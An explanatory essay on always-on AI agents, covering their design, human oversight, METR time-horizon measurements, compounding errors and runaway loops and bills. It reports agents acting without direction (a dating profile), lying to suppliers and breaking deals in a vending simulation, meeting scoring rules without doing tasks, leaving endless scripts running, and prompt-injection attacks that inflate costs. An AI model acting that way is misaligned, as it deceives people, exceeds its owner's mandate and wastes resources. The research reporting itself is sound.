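# Always-on AI agents working without a person in the loop: what they can do, what they can damage and how they are constrained

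## What an always-on agent is and how it starts work by itself

An AI agent is a language model that plans and acts over many steps towards a goal, using tools such as an email account, a web browser or a command line. An always-on agent keeps its state between tasks and starts work by itself, either on a schedule or in response to an event such as an incoming email. Its owner is the person or organisation that set it up and can change or withdraw its permissions. The owner may not be watching while it works. Companies also market these systems as background, persistent, proactive or 24/7 agents.

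People often worry that always-on agents running without constraints could disrupt computer systems or use up money, computing power and data. The risk depends a good deal on how people build them: what starts the agent, how much text it reads each time, which accounts it can access, and whether anybody sees the result.

### The agent cycle

All agents run on the same cycle. The software around the model sends it a text containing the owner's instructions, a description of each tool and a record of what has happened so far. The model replies with the name of a tool and its inputs, for example a search of the mailbox for one supplier's messages. The software runs the search, adds the result to the text and sends it back to the model for the next step. The cycle repeats until the model gives a final answer instead of a tool call, or until the software stops it at a bound, which is a limit on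 turns, time, retries or spending that applies regardless of the model's output.

A model's context is the text it receives as input for each step. Providers count and bill it in tokens, units of text that are on average a little shorter than an English word. Because the model retains nothing between calls, each call has to include the whole context again. If an agent starts with 10,000 tokens and every step adds 2,000, the twentieth call carries 48,000 tokens and the twenty calls together carry 580,000. Providers usually discount repeated text, but the cost of a long task still rises faster than the number of steps.

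Context also has a maximum size. When a long task approaches that limit, the software can shorten the context by summarising the earlier parts, a step called compaction. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, explains that the original messages then leave the context and that the software can recover them only if it stored them elsewhere. Otherwise, the agent loses any instruction that the summary omits. Anthropic's hosted service, Managed Agents, keeps a full log outside the context, and the agent can read back selected parts of it.

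An ordinary coding assistant responds only to events from the user's keyboard, and its one session disappears when the user exits, as The Typical Set's *your agent framework is a chatbot* points out. It is therefore not always-on, and it would miss the events a business produces at three in the morning, when nobody is at the keyboard. Osmani's *Long-running Agents* distinguishes a process that runs for hours or days from an agent whose identity and memory outlast any single task, though many systems do both. An assistant that runs for forty seconds twice a day, for months, is always-on, whereas a coding job that runs all weekend and then ends is only long-running.

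### Asleep most of the time

An always-on agent spends most of its time asleep, using no tokens, according to Anthropic's guide for developers, *Building always-on agents* (2026). "Always on" describes the owner's experience of the product. An event wakes the agent, and it does the work, saves information about what happened, and goes back to sleep. Each such stretch of work is called a run and takes place inside a session, which is the transcript of messages and tool calls.

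Cloudflare, which hosts websites and software for other companies, similarly describes the agents on its platform as "durable identities, not always-on processes" in *Long-running agents*. An agent keeps its stored data and schedules when it hibernates or the machine restarts, but loses anything held only in the program's working memory.

An always-on agent normally pauses between runs. When it uses a lot of computing power, the cause is either many short runs or a run that fails to end.

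### Five parts, and one invoice

Anthropic's guide lists five parts that surround the basic cycle in an always-on agent: an event inbox, timers, memory, permissions and an outbox. In an invented example, a small design studio has an agent with access to its email and accounting software. At 2:10 on a Tuesday morning, a paper supplier emails an invoice for $1,840, due in thirty days.

The *event inbox* receives the notification first. Anthropic warns against the simpler design, in which the mail service calls the agent directly, because two events that arrive together can start competing runs and a crash can lose an event. In the design it recommends, a small program called a handler writes each event to a durable list, usually a database table, and a second program, the worker, reads the list and starts the run. The inbox tracks the status of every event and can discard duplicates. This matters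 to the studio because the mail service sends its notification twice on this occasion, and a careless design would enter the same invoice twice.

The agent then checks the supplier in its *memory*, the notes and records that outlast a run. A note from March records that the supplier usually bills about $600 and that the owner wants to hear about anything unusual. The agent compares the figures and writes a new note with the amount, the due date and the invoice's unpaid status. On its next run, the agent will have only that note from this run unless it goes back to the transcript.

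*Permissions* determine what the agent may do. The studio's agent can read mail and prepare entries in the accounts but cannot release a payment, so it saves the invoice as a draft. The accounting software blocks a payment even if the model tries to make one. An instruction such as "never pay without asking" gives weaker protection because it works only while it stays in the context and the model follows it.

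If the owner forgets the invoice, no new email may arrive to wake the agent, so the agent sets a *timer* for four days before the due date. The software has to keep the timer in durable storage, because a timer in working memory would be lost at the next restart.

The last part is the *outbox*, through which the agent reports its work to the owner. Here the agent leaves a message saying that the bill is three times the usual amount and a draft is ready, and asking whether to go ahead. The studio has set its outbox to hold messages overnight, so this one goes out at eight. The owner's answer arrives in the inbox as a new event and starts another run.

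OpenAI's dots are always-on agents inside ChatGPT, each with its own cloud computer. *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT* (Riley, 2026) describes an early tester who had forgotten to bill a publication. His dot detected the omission, prepared the invoice and waited for his approval before sending it.

### The heartbeat

Timers usually have a specific purpose, like the reminder about the invoice. A heartbeat is a more open-ended timer that wakes the agent to check whether anything needs doing. OpenClaw, a free open-source agent that runs on the owner's machine and takes instructions through messaging apps, made the idea familiar. *Heartbeat*, a page of OpenClaw's documentation that predates version 2.0 of August 2026, describes the mechanism in detail.

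By default the heartbeat runs every 30 minutes, or every hour with certain Anthropic logins. The software skips it, without calling the model, outside any active hours the owner has set or when the checklist file, HEARTBEAT.md, exists but is empty. It delays the heartbeat while a scheduled job is running. Otherwise it sends the model a standard prompt to read the checklist, follow it strictly and not revive tasks from earlier chats. The checklist might include checking the inbox for urgent messages. If nothing needs attention, the model replies with a fixed code word. The software drops the code word and up to 300 characters of any accompanying text, so the owner never sees them.

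Some of the defaults are looser than a new owner might expect. If the checklist file is missing, the heartbeat still runs and the model decides what to do. The heartbeat can run at any hour unless the owner sets active hours. The agent can rewrite its own checklist if the owner asks it to, either directly or in the heartbeat prompt, so one run can change the instructions for the next. Unless the owner names a destination, the heartbeat runs without sending a message to any outside channel, although the session transcript can still record the run.

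Heartbeats can also use a lot of tokens. A heartbeat every half hour makes 48 a day, and by default each one runs in the agent's main session with the conversation history attached. If that history were 50,000 tokens long, the agent would read 2.4 million tokens a day just to find out whether it had anything to do. OpenClaw has a setting that starts each heartbeat in a fresh session, which greatly reduces the number of tokens read. Owners can also give each check on the list its own interval, and the software then skips the model call when no check is due.

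OpenClaw treats scheduled jobs separately from heartbeats. A scheduled job has its own instruction and its own schedule, which may be a single time, a fixed interval or a calendar pattern such as every weekday at seven. It can run in a session separate from the main conversation, in which case OpenClaw creates a task record for it. Heartbeats produce no such record. "Send me the sales figures at seven" is a scheduled job, while "see if anything needs attention" is a heartbeat, which leaves far more to the model's judgement.

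Other developers have adopted the pattern with small changes. In Hermes, an agent from the company Nous Research, the user attaches a heartbeat to a particular conversation, for instance to check every 15 minutes whether a software test has finished. According to Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)*, the agent also stays silent when it has nothing to report, but failures and requests for approval remain visible. To avoid busywork, the prompt includes an instruction to stop when nothing meaningful has changed. This is a sensible precaution, because a model that checks for work dozens of times a day has many chances to conclude wrongly that there is something to do.

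### Where the person is

In practice, there are at least three arrangements for human oversight of an agent, though both people who worry about agents acting alone and people who defend them often talk as though a human is either in charge or not.

In the first, a person approves each action. The agent prepares the step and stops, as the studio's agent did with the invoice. A mistake does little harm at that point, provided the person reads the request before agreeing to it. Waiting for approval also delays the work. The invoice draft sat for almost six hours because the owner was in bed.

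A looser arrangement lets the agent keep working while a person watches and can intervene. Riley reports that owners of dots can open the agent's cloud computer at any time to see what it is doing. Ortiz (2026) reports in *Dots opens up* that OpenAI added an activity view in December 2026, where owners can monitor, stop or redirect background work. These features allow supervision, but only if someone looks at the screen.

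An agent is unattended when no person is watching or approving what it does at that moment. A mistake then stands until someone notices it. An OpenClaw agent on default settings can wake sixteen times in an eight-hour night. In February 2026, Jack Luo, a computer science student, said his OpenClaw agent had created a dating profile for him and begun screening matches without his explicit direction. He found out afterwards.

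The same agent may pass through all three in a day. When a dot has no task, it looks for ways to help, with read-only access to the owner's apps. Later, the owner may open the dot's computer and watch it work for a while, and the dot may then ask for approval before it sends something. OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* tells owners that they choose what the agent can do on its own and can pause it at any time. The degree of human involvement therefore depends on the action and the moment, and is hard to judge from the product's name. An unattended agent can still be checked, because software can refuse an action at any hour.

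### How the products arrived

The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger released the first version of OpenClaw on November 24, 2025, under the name Warelay. It went through several names, one of which drew a trademark complaint from Anthropic, before he settled on OpenClaw at the end of January 2026. By early March it had 247,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, where stars are a rough measure of interest.

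Large companies soon offered hosted services that need no machine at home. OpenAI's workspace agents, released in April 2026, run in the cloud while the user is away and can start on a schedule (Neowin, *OpenAI launches autonomous Workspace Agents in ChatGPT*). On June 9, Anthropic added scheduled runs to Managed Agents (Tech Times, *Claude Managed Agents Add Cron Schedules and Credential Vaults*, 2026). Meta released its personal agent, Muse, in the United States on September 8. On September 29, OpenAI launched dots and introduced automations that start when something changes in a connected app (OpenAI, *ChatGPT release notes*, 2026). *Nine agents now work while you sleep* (Dimache, 2026) also lists Google's Gemini Spark and Microsoft's Copilot Autopilot among the year's always-on products.

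Anthropic attributes the revival of always-on agents to better judgement in recent models and to lower prices, especially for long tasks. On one long coding benchmark, solving a task with its Opus 5.5 model was 78% cheaper than with Opus 5, while the saving on typical workloads was 40%. These are Anthropic's own figures for models it sells, but OpenAI's rollout followed a similar course. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Ortiz that dots went first to subscribers on the expensive Pro plan partly because the feature needs so much computing power. After efficiency improvements, the company extended dots to the cheaper Plus plan on December 2. Each task then needed less computing power, which made room for many more agents, so their total use of computing power did not necessarily fall.

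OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* announced that dots are now also on by default for ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations. An employee in an eligible workspace can create a dot unless an administrator has opted out.

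## How long and how well agents can work unattended

How much an owner can leave to an always-on agent depends on how long a task it can finish without help and how often it gets such tasks wrong. The best-known measurements come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. They show very fast improvement on tasks that a computer can grade, but the evidence from ordinary work is less favorable.

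### The time horizon

METR defines a model's time horizon as the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR times paid professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as they do a set of tasks. An agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the human time, and the horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

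As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, a two-hour horizon describes how hard a task an agent can manage, not how long it can work alone. An agent that succeeds is typically several times faster than a person. The horizon also doesn't limit how long an agent runs, since a weak model stuck on a simple job can keep going all weekend.

When Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about 50 minutes. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added much longer tasks and published the newest results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. The length of the tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

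The trend is more certain than any single estimate. METR warned that its older set of tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. One reason for the uncertainty is that few people complete very long tasks for a benchmark. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours, and the newest set also relies mostly on estimated times.

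ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the older data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. If the human times for the new tasks are equally uncertain, "a work week" could mean 17 to 92 hours.

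Increasing task length by the same multiple is harder at some lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take them 2 minutes. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, which makes the later gains more impressive.

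### Why half the time is not enough

A 50% success threshold suits measurement because the data are most informative there, but it is a poor threshold for deciding whether to leave an agent alone. METR first estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at 14.5 hours for 50% success, later corrected to about 12, but at only about one hour for 80%. Extending the curve through the 14.5-hour and one-hour figures to 99% gives a horizon of about nine seconds. That number shouldn't be taken literally, since it lies far from the tasks used to fit the curve. METR publishes no 99% horizon and explains that measuring one would take many more tasks, all of them very short.

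The average also doesn't show which tasks an agent fails. Among tasks close to its horizon of about two hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Cotra notes that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, but only four reliably. Knowing that the agent can reliably do a particular job is much more useful to an owner than knowing only its horizon. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that reviewers judged at least 16% of the runs scored as successes on tasks over eight hours to be illegitimate, meaning that the agent had met the scoring rule without properly doing the task.

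A failed attempt on a benchmark costs nothing beyond the computing. In a real mailbox, it may leave forty customers with the wrong price.

Real work is also messier than METR's tasks, which have clear instructions and automatic scoring. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its agents succeed at tasks its researchers give them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October the agents finished, without human intervention, 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. The kind of work mattered as much as its length. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, but on 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs a finished model.

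Even when agents succeeded at long tasks, they often relied on human help that an unattended agent would not have. In OpenAI's figures for the first half of the year, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer and investor Ramez Naam (2026) concludes that the popular charts are badly misleading. Naam compared horizons at 80% success and found that estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times those in OpenAI's internal data (about 16 minutes) and 41 times those in Google's (about 9 minutes). The size of the gap is uncertain because one side of the comparison was reconstructed from a general index of AI capability, and because a researcher may interrupt an agent for reasons other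 than failure, such as a change of plan. The direction of the gap agrees with other evidence, though. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard the organisation sets for employees.

Agents appear to be weakest at tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and that its staff found none of the designs useful. Models are improving at this too. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar", whereas every model a year earlier was clearly below it. A heartbeat that prompts an agent to check whether anything needs attention is more like these judgement tasks than like fixing a program that comes with a test.

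### How errors add up, and how repair helps

If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, and errors on different steps are independent, its chance of completing *n* steps without an error is *pⁿ*. An agent that gets each step right 99.9% of the time therefore has about a 37% chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error.

| Correct per step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
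|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 99% | 37% | under 0.01% | practically 0% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | under 0.01% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.999% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

An always-on agent that takes 200 steps a day reaches 1,000 in five days. To have a 99% chance of completing all 1,000 without an error, it would have to average no more than about one error per 100,000 steps.

The table assumes a constant error rate, which does not quite match how real agents fail. With a constant rate, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon, but for Opus 4.6 it was closer to a fourteenth. Failures seem to come more from tasks the model cannot do at all than from slips spread evenly through every task. The table therefore probably underestimates how well agents do on routine jobs and overestimates how well they do on unfamiliar ones.

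It also treats every error as final, although people correct most of their mistakes. Let *e* be the chance of an error at each step and *c* the share of errors that the agent repairs before they matter. The chance of finishing *n* steps with no unrepaired error is then (1 − *e*(1 − *c*))ⁿ. If the agent makes an error on one step in a thousand, repairing half of its errors raises its chance of completing 1,000 steps from 37% to 61%. Repairing 90% of them raises that chance to 90%, the same gain as cutting the error rate to a tenth.

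Repair works only on errors that the agent can undo. If one error in ten is irreversible, such as a payment to the wrong account, an agent that catches all the others still has only a 90% chance of a clean run. The check also has to be independent of the mistake. An agent that has misunderstood its instructions may well check its work against the same misunderstanding and find it correct.

### Long projects in mathematics

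Agents have completed some of their largest projects in mathematics, where software can check their work. Formalising a proof means rewriting it in a language that a computer can verify line by line. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how dozens of Claude agents formalised a proof of the theorem in 11 days in August 2026, under one researcher, Tianyi Peng. They wrote 13 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs, and used about six billion output tokens, an average of more than 6,000 a second. The final proof depends on 29,511 intermediate theorems.

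Peng occasionally gave high-level instructions, such as which theorem to finish soon. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, people also offered encouragement but wrote no mathematics and no Lean code beyond the one-line statement of the goal.

In earlier attempts, the agents made some progress, then lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. They also lost track of which results depended on which and duplicated one another's work, according to Columbia DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026). The project succeeded after the team moved to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a map of all the theorems and their dependencies outside the agents' contexts. An agent could use the map to choose its next piece of work even if it retained little from the previous day.

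Agents also corrected each other. Before an agent tried to prove a statement, others usually checked that it was true as written, which caught several false statements early. On the third day, one agent pointed out a mistake in another's planned approach, which the second agent dropped after checking. The agents were worse at predicting their own progress. On the fifth morning, their shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of a major step, but they finished it that night.

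An earlier, smaller project used far more agents, about 30,000 running on Claude Opus 4.5. Within one week, they formalised a graduate textbook on algebraic combinatorics of more than 500 pages, writing 130,000 lines of Lean in parallel on a shared code base. The researchers estimated that the computing cost no more than the salaries of a team of human experts.

Both projects show that agents can work on a complicated project for days with little supervision. The conditions were unusually favorable, though, because Lean rejects any step that does not follow, so a false step cannot become part of the finished proof. In the calculation above, *c* is therefore close to 1 for errors of logic, and a rejected step wastes only tokens. The main remaining risk is a valid proof of the wrong statement. Anthropic guarded against this with a separate program, which confirmed that the theorem matched the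 accepted wording.

An agent handling an inbox has no comparable check, because no program can certify that an email is tactful, true and addressed to the right customer before it goes out. Software tests provide a partial check for agents working on a server, since they catch many mistakes, but only the kinds somebody thought to test for.

### Agents running shops

Andon Labs, an AI safety company, tests agents on work with no such checker. In its Vending-Bench 2, an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business for a simulated year, managing stock, setting prices and negotiating with suppliers, some of whom are dishonest. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, one run's record spans many millions of tokens, and the headline score is the average of five runs.

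In a competitive version of the vending simulation in summer 2026, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran rival machines on a busy San Francisco street and could email one another under pseudonyms. Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) reports that Opus 5 broke 11 agreements and lied to suppliers.

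The typical failure seems to have changed from losing track of the task to pursuing it dishonestly. In one earlier Andon Labs trial, a confused Claude model tried to call the FBI over a $2 daily charge for its vending machine. Opus 5 stayed on task but made money dishonestly, and an owner who looked only at the balance would have picked it as the best shopkeeper of the three. Newer models are not reliably better behaved. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) judged Claude Fable 5 a step back from Opus 4.8 and described how it rationalised its misconduct. These are simulations scored on money, which may encourage misconduct, but many real owners will set the same goal.

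Andon Labs has also put agents in charge of physical shops. One agent, Mona, brought in 44,000 Swedish kronor in sales and closed business deals, according to Distill Intelligence's *Andon Labs*. It also lost money on an event it took on for the exposure. One shop's sales are weak evidence of whether agents can run a business at a profit.

### What long tasks cost

The price of long tasks is falling faster than that of short ones. With Anthropic's 78% saving on a long coding benchmark, the same budget buys about 4.5 times as many solved tasks, compared with about 1.7 times as many with the 40% saving on typical workloads.

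The cost per solved task includes the cost of failed attempts. If each attempt costs $10 and half succeed, each solved task costs $20. If 80% succeed, it costs $12.50, even if token prices stay the same. This calculation works only if someone can tell which attempts succeeded, which is easy with a benchmark but often slow and expensive with real work.

Private customers can now use agents to complete some long projects. In a small experiment by Anthropic researchers, agents running on three personal Claude subscriptions took three days to formalise Vinogradov's three primes theorem, a substantial result in number theory. Bills can still be large even though tasks have become cheaper. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that AI researchers are spending up to $23,000 a day on coding agents.

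## Loops that do not end and the resources they use

An infinite agentic loop is a cycle of model or tool calls that no limit in the software is guaranteed to end. This is a fault even if the loop eventually stops. Many do, because the model gives a final answer, the account runs out of money or somebody notices.

### How a loop keeps going

Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, trace one such loop in Bisheng, an open-source platform for building AI applications. The code lets a model search the web before it answers:

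1. The code sends the conversation history to the model.
2. The model replies with either an answer or a request for a web search.
3. If the reply is a search request, the code adds the request and a tool message to the history.
4. The code checks the status that came with the reply. If the status is "tool calls", the code returns to the first step with the longer history.

The loop ends only when a reply from the model contains no search request. That usually happens soon, but if the results never contain what the user wanted, the model may keep rewording its query. The code doesn't count searches or track elapsed time. Its exit command only stops the processing of tool requests in the current reply, and the outer loop continues.

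Errors can also start a loop. LiteRAG, another open-source project, requests a plan from a model and repeats the request until it gets one it can read, discarding the error each time. When the model returns an empty reply, a virtual assistant that Nvidia published as a template for developers adds the line "Respond with a real output" to the history and calls the model again. If something in the history caused the empty reply, it is still there on the next attempt.

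### Limits that miss the loop

Most developers build agents with frameworks, which are code libraries that run the agent cycle. The main frameworks offer a limit on turns, but it works only if it covers the part that repeats. Suppose a writing agent has a limit of ten turns per draft, and a reviewing agent sends drafts back for correction. The count restarts with each draft, so if the reviewer rejects every draft, the loop can continue forever without the writer exceeding its limit.

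Always-on agents can also get into a loop by answering each other's emails. Each run might take three turns and end properly, but its reply starts a new run of the other agent. A limit of fifty turns per run would never stop them. The limit would have to count across runs, for instance as a maximum number of replies to each sender per day.

Some apparent spending limits have the same weakness. *This CEO was out at dinner when he caught his AI agent* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that an agent belonging to Branden Jenkins, who runs the billing company Maxio, wasted $1,000 in tokens over a weekend. Jenkins had given the agent a prepaid wallet. *The token wallet that refilled itself* (Churchill, 2026) reports that the wallet charged his card another $1,000 whenever it ran out. The prepaid balance therefore did not limit total spending.

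LobsterPack's *The $3,400 mistake* retells a Reddit user's story about an agent that spent $3,400 in payments of $2 to $5 without triggering the bank's fraud detection. That would have taken at least 680 payments. An anonymous post is weak evidence that this happened, but the failure is plausible because a check on each payment can miss a total that any person would question.

Attackers can drive up the cost of a task even when each step is limited. Tech Times' *AI Agents Can Be Tricked Into Burning Cash* (2026) describes a study, *Beyond Max Tokens*, in which induced chains of tool calls raised the cost of a request by up to 658 times. The agent still completed the task, so an owner who checked only the answer would have seen nothing wrong. Capping the length of each reply would not help much, because the extra cost comes from the number of calls.

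### What a loop costs

Let *c* be the number of tokens in the context at the start, and *d* the number that each turn adds. Turn *k* reads *c* + *d*(*k* − 1) tokens, so *n* turns together read

*nc* + *dn*(*n* − 1)/2

tokens. The second term grows with roughly the square of the number of turns. With *c* = 10,000 and *d* = 1,000, the totals are:

| Turns | Context on the last turn | Total tokens read |
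|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 19,000 | 145,000 |
| 50 | 59,000 | 1.7 million |
| 250 | 259,000 | 33.6 million |
| 500 | 509,000 | 129.8 million |

Doubling the loop from 250 to 500 turns almost quadruples the tokens the model reads. At an illustrative price of $5 per million of these tokens, 250 turns would cost $168 and 500 turns would cost $649, plus the cost of the text the model writes.

The Stevens Institute of Technology estimates that an agent that criticises and redoes its work ten times can use 50 times as many tokens as one that makes a single pass.

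*400 Million Tokens Burned Overnight* describes a real case in which reading also accounted for most of the tokens. Four agents working together normally used about 100 million tokens on a heavy day. In about 15 hours in May 2026, they made 5,080 requests, reading about 400 million tokens and writing about 3 million. On average, they read 79,000 tokens per request and wrote about 600.

Caching, the provider's discount for repeated text, reduces this cost. If repeated text costs a tenth of the normal price, the 500-turn loop costs about $67 instead of $649, but the total still grows with the square of the number of turns.

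The maximum context size can stop a loop by accident. With a maximum of 200,000 tokens, the loop in the table would fill the context on turn 191, after reading about 20 million tokens. The next call would fail, and the loop would end unless the code treated the failure as another error to retry. With a maximum of one million tokens, five times as large, the loop could continue for 991 turns and read 500 million tokens, 25 times as many.

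Compaction slows the growth in cost but removes this accidental limit. If the software shortens the context to 20,000 tokens whenever it reaches 200,000, the model reads about 51 million tokens over the 500 turns instead of 130 million, not counting the tokens used to make the summaries. After the first compaction, however, the loop can continue indefinitely at an average of about 110,000 tokens a turn. The summary may also omit the failed attempts, so the model could try them again.

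Idle heartbeats also add to the bill. At the same illustrative price, 48 heartbeats a day would cost $360 over 30 days if each included a 50,000-token history, or $72 if each ran in a fresh session with only 10,000 tokens of input. Caching may help less here because the provider may drop the cached text in the half hour between heartbeats.

LobsterPack quotes another Reddit user who found that a heartbeat agent was costing $60 a month and doing no useful work. OECD's *AI Agent 'OpenClaw' Causes Academic Fraud and Financial Loss* (2026), an incident database entry, records unexpected losses from continuous operation among OpenClaw users in China but gives no amounts. Costs like these can arise without any loop, because an owner has not worked out what a month of checking will cost.

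### How often code lacks a bound

To measure how common the fault is, Hou and colleagues built IAL-Scan, a program that looks for infinite agentic loops in source code without running it. They collected 6,549 Python projects from GitHub, each with at least one star, and left out tutorials and isolated examples. IAL-Scan maps which parts of a program can call one another, looks for cycles that call a model or tool or keep adding to the stored history, and checks whether each cycle has a limit.

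This produced 340 candidates in 264 projects. A language model, GPT-5.5, removed the cycles that looked harmless, leaving 74 alerts. Two researchers then read the code behind each alert. They confirmed 68 failures in 47 projects and rejected the other six alerts because the code had a bound in a place the program had not recognised.

| What repeats | Confirmed failures |
|---|---:|
| Retries after an error or a rejected result | 17 |
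| Tool calls | 16 |
| Conversation between several agents | 14 |
| A workflow that returns to an earlier stage | 9 |
| Messages that re-enter the agent | 7 |
| Delegation, evaluation or repeated agent runs | 5 |

All 68 lacked a strong limit on the repeating path. In 28 of them, a tool's result controlled whether the code tried again, and in 26 the model's output determined when the code stopped. Some had more than one cause. Hou and colleagues judged that 65 could run up large bills for model calls and that 19 could fill the model's context window.

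The 47 projects are only 0.7% of the sample, which is somewhat reassuring. Default limits in the frameworks are probably partly responsible for the low share. The researchers confirmed the flaws by reading code, so the figure does not measure how often agents ran without stopping. Many of the flawed loops may never do so in practice, because models usually stop calling tools.

The count may also be too low. Hou and colleagues compared IAL-Scan with two simpler methods, a coding agent and direct prompting of a model. They checked 239 places that only the simpler methods had flagged and found seven failures that IAL-Scan had missed. But the comparison covered only the 264 projects where IAL-Scan already had a candidate, so it provides little evidence about misses in the other 6,285. IAL-Scan also covers only Python and eight frameworks.

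A more basic limitation of static analysis, which examines code without running it, is that it generally cannot tell whether an agent is making progress. Hou and colleagues exclude cases where the code looks sound but the agent makes no progress. An agent with a limit of 500 turns counts as bounded, yet it could read 130 million tokens while trying variations of one bad idea. A scan of one project would also miss a loop in which two companies' agents keep answering each other's emails, because neither company's code contains the whole loop. For always-on agents, I expect these omissions to matter more than the seven known misses.

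### Trying to make agents loop

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in operation instead of code. Six OpenClaw agents ran on separate virtual machines, with email accounts, access to the chat service Discord and unrestricted use of a command line. Over two weeks in early 2026, twenty AI researchers used the agents and tried to break them. The study was designed to find which failures were possible, so it gives no failure rates.

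A false alarm led to the looping test. Some of the agents seemed to be answering one another endlessly, and their owner panicked and shut one down. In fact, a person had been prompting them every few messages. The researchers then made four attempts to produce a real loop.

In the first case, a researcher asked an agent called Ash to keep checking for recently changed files until it found none. Ash found one changed file, waited about three minutes and stopped.

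The second request was designed to create an endless loop. Ash had to write the time of each check into the file it was monitoring, so every check would cause another change. Ash started two background scripts with no end condition and reported that the setup was complete. When the researcher asked what would happen with ten files, Ash correctly said that this would waste resources and that the scripts would be hard to stop later. It left both scripts running and offered to build a larger version.

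For the third attempt, Ash contacted another agent, Flux, to compare notes. Flux mistook its own Discord messages for those of a second Flux and began posting its source code to compare itself with the other. After about six minutes, Flux recognized its mistake and ended the conversation.

The fourth attempt succeeded. The researcher told Ash and Flux to answer each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question. The exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. During that time, the agents designed a protocol for coordinating agents, and Flux scheduled a job to check for new messages indefinitely.

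The 60,000 tokens that the two agents reportedly used in nine days would cost 30 cents at $5 per million tokens, and $3 even at $50 per million. A single heartbeat with a 50,000-token history uses almost as many. If the figure leaves out the history that each agent reread, the true cost was higher but probably still small. The cost of a loop depends as much on its pace as on its duration, and these agents exchanged messages slowly.

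The agents were also doing what they had been told, since a request to answer every message with a question has no natural end. It is more worrying that the request came from someone other than their owner, because a stranger could start the exchange and the owner would pay for it. Shapira and colleagues cite earlier work in which prompt injection caused infinite action loops with a success rate above 80%, so deliberate attacks may be much more effective than these four attempts.

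A token count would miss the problem with Ash's background scripts. An ordinary script can run without calling the model, so it may use no tokens while it occupies the machine. A limit on the agent's turns would not stop the script, because the agent has already finished its run. Flux's scheduled job, by contrast, can keep waking the model, and each check may add to the bill.

In a separate test, a researcher asked two other agents, Doug and Mira, to remember all their conversations with her. Each created a file that grew with every exchange. She then sent about ten emails with attachments of about 10 MB, after which the mail server stopped working normally. The agents had not warned their owner about the growing storage.

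Ten such emails total only about 100 MB, and anyone can send large attachments to a small mailbox, whether or not an agent runs it. The growing memory files are more specific to agents, because a stranger's polite request caused storage use to grow without limit.

The same study found that its agents seldom acted on their own initiative. Heartbeats and scheduled jobs let them work towards a goal without being asked, but the agents usually requested detailed instructions, even when told to act autonomously. Technical faults may partly explain this, since scheduled tasks often failed to run, but the pattern continued after an upgrade fixed some of the faults.

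This is good evidence that an agent left switched on will not necessarily find ways to use more resources. It is weaker evidence about agents at the end of 2026, because the study used Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5, and newer products such as OpenAI's dots encourage more initiative.

### Runaway bills

Reported bills from runaway agents range from about a thousand dollars to tens of thousands, and some rest on much better evidence than others.

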